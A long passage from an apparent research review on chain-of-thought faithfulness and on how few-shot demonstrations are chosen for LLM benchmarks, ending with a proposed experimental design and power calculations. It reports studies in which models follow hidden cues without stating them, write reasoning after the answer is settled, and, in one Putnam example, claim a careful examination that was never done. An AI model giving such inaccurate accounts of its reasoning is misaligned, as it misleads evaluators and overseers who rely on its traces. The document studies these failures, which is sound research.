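Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared prompts with 25 biased examples, 25 unbiased examples and no examples. Models had to say which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, with cues such as asterisks around one option. Biased examples made reasoning models follow the cues more, but didn't make Gemini 2.5 Flash mention them more often. In a separate test without images, the right answer always came first in the examples, and even reasoning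 models rarely mentioned this pattern. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable.

The examples in these two studies contained answers but no reasoning. The studies show that a prompt's contents can influence an answer without appearing in the trace, but not whether correct reasoning in the examples would make this unstated influence more or less common.

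### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

A more direct test alters the reasoning that a model has written for the test question. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with an Anthropic model that had 175 billion parameters. They used eight multiple-choice benchmarks and collected 100 traces for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They altered the traces in four ways:

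- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- They had a model that could not see the question reword the beginning of the trace, then let the original model continue.
- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

In one algebra example, the model's answer depended on its written reasoning. The question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%, which is correct. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it continued with 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

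The table gives results for five of the benchmarks. The last two columns show roughly how often the change altered the answer, averaged over the places where the researchers made it.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
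| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in easy science. But this dependence did not always improve accuracy much. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but added only about one point to the score, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

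Dots in place of the reasoning did not raise accuracy on any benchmark, so the gains from reasoning don't come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which suggests that the useful information is in its content rather than its exact wording.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's. They conclude that larger models tend to reason less faithfully. However, a model that is accurate both with and without reasoning can change few of its answers. On ARC Easy, the largest model scored 96% with and without reasoning, so its answers could differ on at most 8% of questions, no matter how faithful the traces were. The researchers also note that a trace written after the model settled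 on an answer can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

### The influence of the last line

Most traces end by stating the answer, which complicates tests of this kind. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave open models GSM8K questions together with complete solutions from the dataset, and asked for the final answer. Some of the solutions had errors in the steps, some had the wrong number in the last line ("The answer is ..."), and some had both. These are the percentages of correct answers:

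| Steps | Last line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Errors in the steps hardly mattered when the last line was right. If the last line was wrong, the models usually repeated the wrong number, even after correct steps. Correct steps still raised accuracy by 31 to 38 points in that case, so they did affect some answers.

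This can mislead researchers who want to know which steps matter. Errors in the last third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. Most of that drop came from the sentence that stated the answer. When Garcia removed only that sentence, errors in the last third lowered accuracy from 96% to just 92%.

The position of a wrong answer also affects how often the model repeats it. Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when the same answer came in a heading before the question.

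At least in one small model, the effect doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the reasoning. Garcia put wrong answers at the end of Qwen2.5-3B's own solutions to 300 problems. The model repeated the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 63% when the solutions came from the dataset, a difference small enough to be chance.

Larger models followed the wrong last line less often. Mistral-7B did so in 98% of cases, Qwen3-14B in 48%, Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters) in 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in 1%. The problem is therefore most serious for small open models, which researchers use in many experiments on demonstrations.

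These results concern models reading a finished solution. The models did seem to need the steps when writing their own. When Garcia interrupted Qwen2.5-3B after the first step of its own solution and asked for the answer, it was right 2% of the time. That rose to 27% after three steps and 56% when it finished.

Garcia argues that earlier studies may have confused where a trace states its answer with where the model computes it, and presents a new experiment on GSM8K as a repetition of the protocol by Lanham and colleagues. But Lanham and colleagues used other benchmarks, and after inserting a mistake they let the model write the rest of the trace, so the last line could change along with the steps. They also knew that the last steps nearly always state the answer, so they avoided rewording complete traces.

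The result therefore weakens claims about which part of a trace determines the answer. It casts much less doubt on the broader finding that the model relied on its reasoning more in algebra than in easy science. It also casts less doubt on experiments with invalid demonstrations, because the answer lines in those prompts belong to other questions.

### Larger and newer models

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models with 32 to 671 billion parameters read altered versions of their own reasoning traces. On AIME 2025 problems, accuracy did not change when the traces contained three inserted false answers for every appearance of the true one. This fits the trend towards greater resistance in larger models, but the test was easier than Garcia's because the true answer was still in the trace.

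In the mathematics experiments, hiding every digit reduced accuracy to zero, while hiding all the letters raised it by 4.7 points. Shuffling the lines of a trace made almost no difference on AIME but lowered one model's programming score from 55.9% to 46.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models extract answers from the numbers and symbols in a trace and largely ignore the prose. But answers to AIME problems are themselves numbers, so hiding the digits also hides any statement of the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models used the calculations or just found the stated answer.

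Intermediate results can help a model. In *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), giving a model one intermediate step with its answer helped nearly as much as giving it a much longer part of the solution without answers.

Chen and colleagues also identified a problem with experiments that damage a trace and then let the model continue freely. With no reasoning in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46.3% of the AIME problems by generating new reasoning when it could write without a length limit. When the prompt made it state an answer immediately, it solved none. If a model's score doesn't fall after its trace is damaged, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have detected the damage and started over.

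*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests 16 models, including several commercial ones, by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time. The researchers call a step necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if it alone is enough to recover the answer. On GSM8K, they rated 4.8% of steps as necessary for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.8% for GPT-5.4, but 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 91.3% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning and that training by reinforcement learning makes it genuine.

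The figure can be low even when the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer. If we delete "40 − 12 = 28" from the lamp solution, the next step is still "28 + 9 = 37". The model may have needed the first step to write the second, even though it no longer needs it to give the answer. Traces that repeat their intermediate results will score low on this test for the same reason.

Some of the high figures are suspicious too. One task was to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The model o4-mini recovered its answer from a single sentence of its reasoning only 1.6% of the time, when guessing would succeed about half the time. This is probably because the script couldn't find an answer in most of the responses. If it also counted missing answers as changed answers when a step was removed, the steps would look more necessary than they were.

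Similarly, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the same reviews when asked to answer without reasoning, in three prompt formats. Basu and Chakraborty take this as evidence that the model cannot do the task without reasoning. But 0% is again far below chance, so a fault in the format or the marking is a more plausible explanation.

They also tested whether a prompt can make reasoning more faithful. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the share of necessary steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. They conclude that faithfulness is a property of the model and not the prompt. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 100 film reviews and one model, especially since they changed the instructions and not the demonstrations.

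None of these studies directly tested whether reasoning is more faithful with ground-truth demonstrations than with self-generated ones or none. The effect may vary by task. When a model can't solve a problem without a demonstrated method, as with GPT-3.5 and addition in base 9, it has to carry out the steps to get the answer. On a familiar task, it may copy the style of the demonstrated reasoning but reach its answer as it would have without the demonstrations.

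Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined whether the answer was settled inside nine open models before it appeared in the reasoning trace. After each step, they estimated the probability that the model's internal state assigned to the right answer, and treated the answer as settled once this exceeded 30%. This signal matched the text on 61.9% of steps, averaged over seven benchmarks. Most mismatches were steps written after the answer was apparently settled, and replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

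The agreement varied widely between tasks. It was 91% for Llama-3.1-8B on the short proofs of PrOntoQA, but 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark called ProsQA. The method tracks only the right answer, so it can't detect when a model reaches a wrong answer early and then writes reasoning to support it.

### Unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts

All these tests plant a cue, alter a trace or examine the network. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, then swapped the two and asked again. If the answer to one version is yes, the answer to the other must be no.

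For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, and it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one response, the reasoning correctly placed the river in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the Salar, a salt flat, in Argentina, in the Southern. When they asked whether the Salar lies south of the river, the correct answer was yes, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. The reasoning in one of these was that "south of" means little for places on different continents, which conflicts with the earlier response, although each trace looks reasonable on its own.

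Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 such pairs. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model's errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Earlier versions of the study gave rates from 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell after the researchers removed ambiguous questions, so those questions had caused much of what first looked like unfaithful reasoning.

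In some of the remaining cases, the different wording may have led the model to recall a different fact, and its trace could then accurately report reasoning from a false premise. But in about 18% of flagged pairs for a typical model, the model used the same facts in both versions and argued from them differently, which faulty recall cannot explain.

An answer score tends to hide this behaviour. A model that always answers no gets exactly one question right in each pair, and its reasoning on that question may be flawless. It scores 50% on the benchmark without making a consistent comparison in any pair.

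### Grading answers and grading steps

Unfaithful reasoning doesn't make an answer score wrong. If a model answers 80% of a benchmark correctly, that figure is accurate however it got the answers. The trouble starts when someone presents it as the share of problems that the model can reason through. Let A be the share of responses with the right answer, and V the share with the right answer and no faulty steps. As a measure of valid reasoning, the answer score is inflated by

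A − V

If 15 of the 80 correct answers rest on a faulty step, the score overstates correct reasoning by 15 percentage points, though it is still accurate as a count of correct answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends judging answers and traces separately. It calls a trace valid if each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with each other and with the conclusion.

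The gap between correct answers and faithful reasoning can be large. *GRACE* (2026) tests reasoning about a supplied text and checks every step against that text. It calls a step unfaithful if it departs from the text, not if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. At that rate, if 40 of 100 traces contained such a step, a script that checks only answers would accept about 20 of those 40.

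Some of those traces may deserve credit. In one case *GRACE* describes, the model corrected its mistake and then reached the right answer by a sound step. A rule that rejects any trace with an error would count this as a failure. Such a rule especially penalizes reasoning models, whose traces often include false starts.

Arcuschin and colleagues found a clearer case of unearned credit among correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n above 1. Its answer, that only n = 1 works, is correct, but the response contains no such examination. A script that checks only the final answer would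 give this guess full marks, although the competition requires a proof.

The researchers class this as unfaithful, partly because the same model calls the step invalid when asked about it in a new conversation. This shows that the model can detect the gap, but not that it had an unwritten reason for its answer. The case is stronger evidence that grading by final answer overstates how often the reasoning is valid than that the written reasoning left something out. Such shortcuts were about 17 percentage points less common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

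The gap is sometimes small. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for individual steps. It answered 14 of 30 AIME 2025 problems correctly (46.7%), and a judge model found no faulty steps in those solutions. For a comparison model trained without these rewards, the judge found faulty steps in two solutions with correct answers and no faulty steps in four solutions with wrong answers. Correct steps shouldn't lead to a wrong answer, so in each of those four, either the judge missed an error or the solution was incomplete.

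Judges of this kind make many mistakes. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, experts checked 15 steps that a judge model had flagged as faulty in responses with correct answers, and found that only 7 were real errors. Even combined with an automatic arithmetic check, the judge found 36% of the faulty steps in these responses. False alarms can therefore make an automatic estimate of A − V too high, and missed errors can make it too low, so a reported gap of zero may mean only that the judge missed the errors.

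Human graders avoid some of these problems, but the score also depends on how their marks are combined. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people graded 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to hard mathematical problems and accepted 58% of the steps. A benchmark that reported the average mark per step would give Claude Sonnet 4 over 50%, although only 4 of its 72 solutions (under 6%) were correct throughout. That score would be far more misleading about the model's ability to solve whole problems than marking only the answers is on many benchmarks.

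Ground-truth demonstrations could affect A and V differently. A model that learns a method from them may make fewer faulty steps, raising both A and V. If it learns only the layout, it may write tidier traces whose faults are harder for a judge to find, and measured V would then rise more than true V. The intervention filter described earlier removes some faulty traces before they become demonstrations, but it doesn't check what the model writes for the test question.

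Even perfect grading of steps would not measure faithfulness, because a model that copies 37 from a hint and then writes two correct sums would pass. Changing the hint to 41 without changing the question could expose the copying, since a model that adds and subtracts to get its answer will still answer 37.

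## How published evaluations choose demonstrations, and how to isolate their effect

To find out whether the prompt behind a published score contained correct reasoning, a reader usually has to check a settings table in an appendix. An entry such as "3-shot CoT" means the prompt contained three demonstrations with reasoning, but it doesn't show who wrote the reasoning or whether anyone checked it.

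### The fixed prompts of BIG-Bench Hard

Suzgun and colleagues, who assembled BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) in 2022, publicly released three hand-written examples with reasoning for each of its 23 tasks, and evaluators have reused them since. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, describes BBH as a de facto standard for measuring general reasoning. Fixed prompts make scores from different groups easier to compare, but mistakes in the prompts carry over to every evaluation that uses them.

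The three errors that Schaeffer and colleagues found vary in seriousness. In the arithmetic example, −41 becomes −61. In Navigate, which asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, the example puts the walker at (0, 7) instead of (0, 0). The error in Web of Lies is only a misspelled name ("Vine" for "Vina"), which is hardly a logical error.

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, also corrected wrong coordinates in Navigate and a film question whose options split the title "They Shoot Horses, Don't They" into two films. They missed at least one other error, in the sports example they print, which treats the Western Conference Finals as part of the NBA Finals instead of the round before.

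These slips probably have little effect on scores, since Codex did almost as well on BBH when Schaeffer and colleagues made the reasoning in every example invalid. But they mean that "3-shot CoT" on BBH is not quite ground-truth reasoning. Suzgun and colleagues accepted the corrections from Schaeffer and colleagues, so there are now at least two versions of the prompts. If a paper reports only the number of examples, readers can't tell which version it used.

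### Who still uses demonstrations

Many evaluators take their demonstrations from software. *ShopX* (2026), a report on a model for online shopping, and *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing models, both used lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source program for running benchmarks. For GSM8K, *ShopX* took the first eight examples from a list and graded the last number in each response. Cheng and colleagues found that a similar grading rule in OpenCompass had made demonstrations look more useful than they were.

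Other papers describe their own settings. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times, and *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers a model after its later stages of training. *No Second Run* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) test base models, and *SUPERNOVA* (2026) tests models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of demonstrations in the prompt:

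| Paper | Models tested | BBH | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShopX* | Shopping model | 3 | GSM8K 8, MATH-500 0 |
| *ThinkBit* | Compressed models, ordinary mode | 3 | GSM8K 8 |
| *ThinkBit* | Compressed models, thinking mode | not tested | AIME 0, MATH-500 0 |
| *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* | Looped models, no chat format | 3 | GSM8K 8, MATH-500 4 |
| *Turing LLM Post-Training* | Post-trained model | 3 | GSM8K 4, MATH 4, MATH-500 0 |
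| *No Second Run* | Base models | 3 | MATH-500 0 |
| *K2-Horizon* | Base models | 0 | GSM8K 0 |
| *SUPERNOVA* | Reasoning models | 0 | MATH-500 0 |

Demonstrations with reasoning are still common in 2026, mainly for base models and for models that answer without a separate thinking phase. *No Second Run* uses no examples for nearly every benchmark but keeps the usual three for BBH. But the type of model no longer determines the prompt. *K2-Horizon* could test its base models without examples, probably because their training data included instructions and conversations from early on. *Turing LLM Post-Training* gives a fully trained model five examples with reasoning on GPQA Diamond. It also uses four examples for MATH but none for MATH-500, which is a subset of MATH, so the two scores differ in more than the choice of problems.

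In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), the ordinary model saw three BBH examples with reasoning before the test question, while the thinking model saw only the question. Each prompt may have suited its model, but the difference in the models' scores combines the effects of training and prompting.

*No Second Run* tried several prompts for one competitor, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, whose results depended heavily on the prompt, and reported its highest score on each benchmark. This favors Gemma, because its scores are closer to the best it can achieve, while the other models' scores come from a default prompt. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the winning prompt would do on new questions.

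Papers often omit the source of the reasoning. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* identifies its MATH-500 examples as those from Minerva, an earlier Google model, but the table in *Turing LLM Post-Training* gives only "4-shot CoT" for GSM8K. Huang and colleagues give more detail about where their examples came from, and they reused each list word for word with every model and method.

### Why DeepSeek tests R1 without examples

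*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says of DeepSeek's R1 model that "few-shot prompting consistently degrades its performance," and advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. The researchers rewrote the usual prompts for MMLU-Pro, C-Eval and CLUEWSC to remove the examples, explaining more cautiously that the reasoning in them "may hurt" R1. They still list DROP, a benchmark of questions about passages, as a three-example test.

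The drops that Wang and colleagues measured in other reasoning models support this choice for difficult mathematics and science, but "consistently" is too strong for other tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of approval, and its accuracy rose from 76.77% without examples to 91.29% with 30. Examples can show how much praise separates the top two levels, which R1 couldn't work out by reasoning.

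DeepSeek's choice also affects comparisons with rival models. Guo and colleagues had trouble accessing OpenAI's o1 from China, so they took its scores from OpenAI's reports and could not ensure that both models were given the same prompts.

### A standard for examples without reasoning

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tried to standardize these choices in *OLMES*, which specifies a prompt with five examples for each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They chose the examples by hand from the training data and balanced the answers, avoiding sets in which, say, four of the five answers are A. Balancing guards against the kind of answer pattern that models followed in the faithfulness experiments.

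Published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, show why a standard is needed. On one leaderboard, Llama2-13B scored 59.4% and Llama3-8B 60.2%. In Meta's documentation for Llama 3, the same models scored 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 examples. The main difference is that the leaderboard compared the probabilities of the full answers, while Meta showed the model all the options and had it choose a letter. The apparent gap between the models grew from about 1 point to 11 for reasons unrelated to reasoning in the demonstrations.

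OLMES is for base models, and its examples give answers without reasoning. It specifies exactly which questions to put in the prompt, but not whether a person or a model should write the reasoning.

### Where reasoning helps at all

The source of the reasoning can matter only on tasks where reasoning affects the score. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found 110 that compared written reasoning with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. These are the average gains from reasoning:

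| Type of task | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning, such as following an algorithm | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

The paper also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same pattern. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. Prompts with reasoning examples performed about as well as prompts that only asked the model to reason.

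Sprague and colleagues first released the study in 2024, and the 2025 version still covers only papers written before reasoning models became common. The results for three newer models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) show the same split. Averages over so many experiments also hide exceptions, such as the rule-finding tasks on which reasoning lowered scores. Still, an experiment on the source of demonstrated reasoning should use mathematics, logic or algorithmic tasks. A null result on a test of common knowledge would be hard to interpret, because the model might score the same without reasoning.

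### A design that changes only the reasoning

Existing comparisons often change the example questions, the length of the traces or the use of the answer key along with the source of the reasoning. A cleaner experiment would choose, say, eight example questions and keep them in the same order, with the same answers and layout, in every prompt. Only the traces would differ:

- D_G contains ground-truth traces that someone has checked line by line.
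- D_S contains the model's first trace for each question, whether right or wrong.
- D_F contains the model's first trace that reaches the right answer.
- D_B contains the ground-truth traces with their steps damaged.

A further prompt, ∅, has no demonstrations but makes the same request to reason and specifies the same answer format. All five prompts go to the same model with the same test questions. The useful comparisons are then:

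| Contrast | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| S(D_G) − S(∅) | The net effect of correct demonstrations, including format, method and distraction |
| S(D_G) − S(D_B) | The contribution of correct steps |
| S(D_B) − S(∅) | The effect of format and structure, less any harm from the errors |
| S(D_G) − S(D_S) | The effect of replacing the model's own work with ground truth, in both correctness and style |
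| S(D_F) − S(D_S) | The benefit of using the answer key to select traces |
| S(D_G) − S(D_F) | The effect of the source when every trace reaches the right answer |

Keeping the answers identical across prompts causes a problem when the model's trace is wrong. Suppose the model solves the bus problem as 18 − 7 − 4 = 7. A demonstration that still ends with the correct answer, 15, contradicts itself and may teach the model to disregard its reasoning. Ending with 7 avoids the contradiction, but then the answers differ between prompts. Keeping the correct answer ensures that only the reasoning changes, and a second run with the model's own answers would show whether the contradiction matters.

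The example questions also have to be hard enough for D_S and D_F to differ. If the model solves 80% of them at the first attempt, the two sets will differ in only one or two of the eight traces on average, and will be identical about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). If it solves half of them, about four traces will differ. Questions that the model never solves have no trace for D_F, so the evaluator must drop them from every prompt. This is a loss, because ground-truth reasoning may help most on those questions. A separate run could use them to compare D_G with D_B and ∅.

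To match length, an evaluator could sample many traces for each question and consider only those within about 10% of the length of the ground-truth trace. This selection doesn't use the answer key, but it may still favor good or bad traces, so the same rule should apply to D_S and D_F. Cutting or padding traces would be worse, since it would change their content. Style is harder to match, but an evaluator could add another prompt in which the model has rewritten the ground-truth traces in its own words and a person has checked that the steps are still the same. If the model scores higher with the rewritten traces than with the originals, it benefits from familiar wording.

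The damaged demonstrations should come in at least two versions, one with unrelated errors and one that repeats the same error throughout, because a model can learn a wrong method from repeated errors. Huang and colleagues set a partial precedent by comparing clean and damaged examples in otherwise fixed lists, but they did not include self-generated traces.

### Harder test questions

The test should include problems that need more steps than the demonstrations show, so that copying the length of a demonstration doesn't work. An evaluator could demonstrate two-step problems, test on two-step and six-step problems, and report the results separately.

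The benefit of demonstrations will probably shrink on longer problems even if the model has learned the method. In the worked example of the Bayesian theory, two demonstrations raised the probability of choosing the right method from 0.2 to 0.96, and the model carried out each step correctly 90% of the time. The gain in accuracy is then

- two steps: 0.76 × 0.9² ≈ 62 points
- six steps: 0.76 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 40 points

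We should therefore expect a fall from 62 to 40 points if the model has learned the method but makes occasional mistakes. A fall to nearly zero would suggest that it had copied the number of steps or some other feature of the short examples.

BBH is a poor source of test questions for strong models, because demonstrations can't add much when a model gets almost everything right without them. *SUPERNOVA* describes BBH as saturated, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* points out that most BBH questions need only a few steps.

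### How many questions the comparison needs

Suppose that a model scores about 80% on 1,000 questions with each of two prompts. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 1.8 points

and the 95% interval would extend 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points, on either side of the measured difference.

But both prompts use the same questions, and most questions are easy or hard for the model whichever prompt it gets. Let g now be the share that it answers correctly only with the first prompt, and h the share that it answers correctly only with the second. The difference between the scores is g − h, and its standard error is

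√[(g + h − (g − h)²) / n]

where n is the number of questions. Only questions whose outcome changes contribute. If 10% of outcomes change, roughly evenly in both directions, the standard error is √(0.1/1000), or 1 point, and the interval is about ±2 points. Unrelated results would differ on 32% of questions at this accuracy, which gives ±3.5 points again. The advantage of pairing thus depends on how many outcomes change:

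| Share of outcomes that change | 95% interval with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 5% | ±1.4 points |
| 10% | ±2.0 points |
| 22% | ±2.9 points |
| 32% | ±3.5 points |

The 22% row corresponds to Li and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K with human-written and self-written examples. Cheng and colleagues' counts imply about 14% for Llama-3.1-8B with and without demonstrations.

The reported differences between human-written and self-generated reasoning are mostly about as large as these intervals. They ranged from 2.0 to 3.6 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and in Li and colleagues' experiment the model's own examples never led by more than 2.3 points. With 1,000 questions, an analysis that ignored the pairing would miss most of these differences. Even a paired analysis, with 10% of outcomes changing, would find a true 2-point difference significant only about half the time.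 Detecting it 80% of the time would take almost 2,000 questions.

A simple alternative is the sign test, which Cohen and Cohen used to check whether altering a trace changed its correctness. It uses only the questions whose outcome changed and tests whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would. If 100 of 1,000 outcomes change, a 60-to-40 split gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while a 61-to-39 split gives 0.035. Whether a difference of about 2 points counts as significant can therefore depend on one question.

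Many published comparisons use far fewer questions. Cohen and Cohen compared ordinary BBH demonstrations with a version laid out like the output of a program, using at most about 190 test questions for most tasks. Differences of 8.4 points or more were statistically significant, but differences of 4.9 points or less were not. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) used 200 cases per setting to find the best number of examples for each of five models. It reports that two examples worked best for Gemini Flash Lite, but the scores for every number tried, from zero to eight, lie within 3.6 points of each other, which could easily be chance with so few cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score fell from 0.91 without examples to 0.64 with two, a drop much too large to be chance.

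With the 30 AIME problems from one year, the paired interval is about ±11 points if 10% of outcomes change. Guo and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem to estimate R1's accuracy. Repeated sampling reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but it doesn't make the 30 problems more representative of competition mathematics.

Gu and colleagues accept using 1,000 questions from larger benchmarks, because choices such as prompt formatting usually affect scores more than extra questions would. That is sensible for comparing scores from different laboratories. But when every prompt uses the same format, much of that variation cancels out, so it is worth using more questions.

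The intervals above also assume one fixed set of demonstrations. Another eight questions, or another order, could give a different result. Suppose that the true difference between two sources of reasoning varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 2 points. The interval for the average difference is then not ±2 points with a single set but

1.96 × √(1² + 2²) ≈ ±4.4 points

With ten sets, the variation between sets contributes 2/√10, or about 0.6 points, to the standard error, and the interval shrinks to ±2.3 points or less. Running the five prompts in this design on 1,000 questions then takes 41,000 responses, because the prompt without demonstrations runs only once. An evaluator who can collect only a fraction of that would do better to test several sets on fewer questions than one set on all of them.
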